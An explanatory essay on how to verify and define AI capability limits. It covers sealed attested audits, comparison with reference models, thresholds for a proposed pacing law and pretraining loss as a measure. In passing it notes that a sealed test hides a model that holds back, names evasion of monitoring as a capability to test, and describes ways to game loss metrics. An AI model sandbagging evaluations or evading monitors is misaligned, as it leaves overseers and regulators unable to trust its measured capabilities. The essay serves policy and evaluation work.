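A few researchers have built the equivalent of an information barrier for AI tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The basic procedure is simple:

1. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the test questions.
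2. The hardware signs a hash of everything inside, so that both sides can check which model, test and scoring program are in use.
3. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

The prototype showed that the method works, but it ran common tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, so there were no real secrets to protect. In an actual evaluation, the developer would want to hide the model and the evaluator would want to hide the questions. A developer that saw the questions could train the model on them, so a secret test would stay useful for longer than a public one. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

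Certification and authentication remain necessary, and they depend on the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese inspector might not trust a signature from an American chip, and vice versa. The inspector also needs evidence that the model in the sealed computer is the one the developer uses.

The larger problem is that a single score hides why a model failed. An evaluator who reads the model's answers can notice that it misunderstood the task, lacked a tool or seemed to hold back, and can then try another approach. Behind the barrier, the evaluator sees only the score, so all of these look like low ability. A sealed test therefore supports a claim that a model is above a limit better than a claim that it is below. Anthropic takes the opposite approach with its own models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with the embedded evaluators it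 had planned.

### No stronger than a named model

A developer could avoid an absolute scale by comparing its model with a public one. The public model would serve the same purpose as a warhead template, except that the new model would only have to be no stronger than it, rather than match it. Anthropic already describes unreleased models this way. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company called one of them a "noticeable improvement" on Claude Mythos 5, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

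Comparing a model with a reference model solves some problems that inspectors face with warheads. If everyone can run the reference model, nobody has to prove that it is genuine, and giving both models the same tasks and tools reduces chance errors. Suppose two models each solve about half of their tasks. If evaluators give each model a different set of 500 tasks, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The standard error falls to 2 points if both models attempt the same 500 tasks and get different results on a fifth of them.

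The claim also reveals little, because rivals learn only an upper limit set by a reference model they can already study. But two models with equal average scores can differ greatly in one dangerous skill, so the parties would need a separate comparison, with its own tolerance, for each skill that worried them. If the reference is a commercial service, the company could change it without notice, so both sides would need the hash of a fixed copy.

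### How much stronger is "significantly greater"?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law in November 2026 that would need a comparison of this kind. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. According to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

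The passage has no figure for "significantly greater." A law would need to specify a scale, a reference model and a minimum gap. The scores in Kaplan's post show how much the gap depends on the reference model. The table compares each of three unreleased Claude models with the strongest Claude model released by the end of the same month and with the previous unreleased model. The released models are Fable 5.1 for August, Opus 5.5 for September and Fable 5.2 for November. Anthropic did not release Fable 5.2 until November 9, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

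| Unreleased model | Score | Gap over best released model | Gap over previous unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | 1.2 | not known |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

With a minimum gap of 5 points, the November model would have to wait if the law used released models as the reference. If the law used the previous unreleased model, the September model would have to wait instead.

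A developer could also advance in small steps. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 169.9, and later releases scored 174.6 in August, 177.4 in September and 179.4 in November. Each release scored less than 5 points above the one before, but the total gain was 9.5 points. To prevent this, the law could compare each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. Even then, a 5-point difference could be partly chance, because Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was almost 7 points wide.

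*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities." Any advance counts, so the commitment avoids the question of how large one must be. Measurement error would make a model that merely equaled the current best appear to be ahead about half the time, but that mistake would only cause a two-week delay.

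Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate is for a rule that covers every small improvement, so the delay would be shorter if the rule covered only large ones. The definition of "significantly greater" could matter as much as the number of days.

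### What Kaplan suggests measuring

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different scale in November. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word fragment that actually comes next, the loss over n fragments is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ.

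A lower loss means better predictions. Loss comes closer to a physical quantity than any test score, because it has an exact definition and doesn't become less useful over time as tests do. But it depends on the text used to measure it, so developers would need a shared set of texts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily supply one.

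Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows this for four OpenAI models and gives their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

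A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Developers could also make the loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet the model could still be very capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could make those models less safe.

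He therefore suggests keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measures: a general capability score after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much humans remain involved in that research. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest unreleased models. These measures would be harder to game than loss alone, because a developer can lower its capability score only by making its product worse or by cheating. But the parties would need a threshold for each measure, or a rule for combining them.

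Publishing the actual figures also reveals more than a pass or fail would. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand." Kaplan's chart disclosed three unreleased Anthropic models, including one well ahead of the company's best product.

### The case for coarse limits

Testing a model against a coarse public limit, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, reveals few of the developer's secrets because many models will be on the same side of it. Measurement error matters less when a model is far from the limit. A developer can also adopt such a limit without waiting for a scale that everyone accepts. Larsen and colleagues support even a limit on loss, which developers could game, because it would set a baseline that others could improve.

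If a capability limit has two reasonable interpretations, nobody can prove that a developer broke it. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found its capability limits "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. A developer under commercial pressure can choose whichever reading suits it, and so can a government that wants to block a competitor's model. Lifland expects contested judgments to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but would still give the government the power to block models because the alternative is to trust the companies.

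Coarse limits work best when a developer claims that its model is above one. If the claim is wrong, the main harm is usually unnecessary caution. A claim that a model is below a coarse limit is weaker evidence, and a rival state would have little reason to rely on it without seeing the tests and how hard the evaluators had tried to get the model above the limit.
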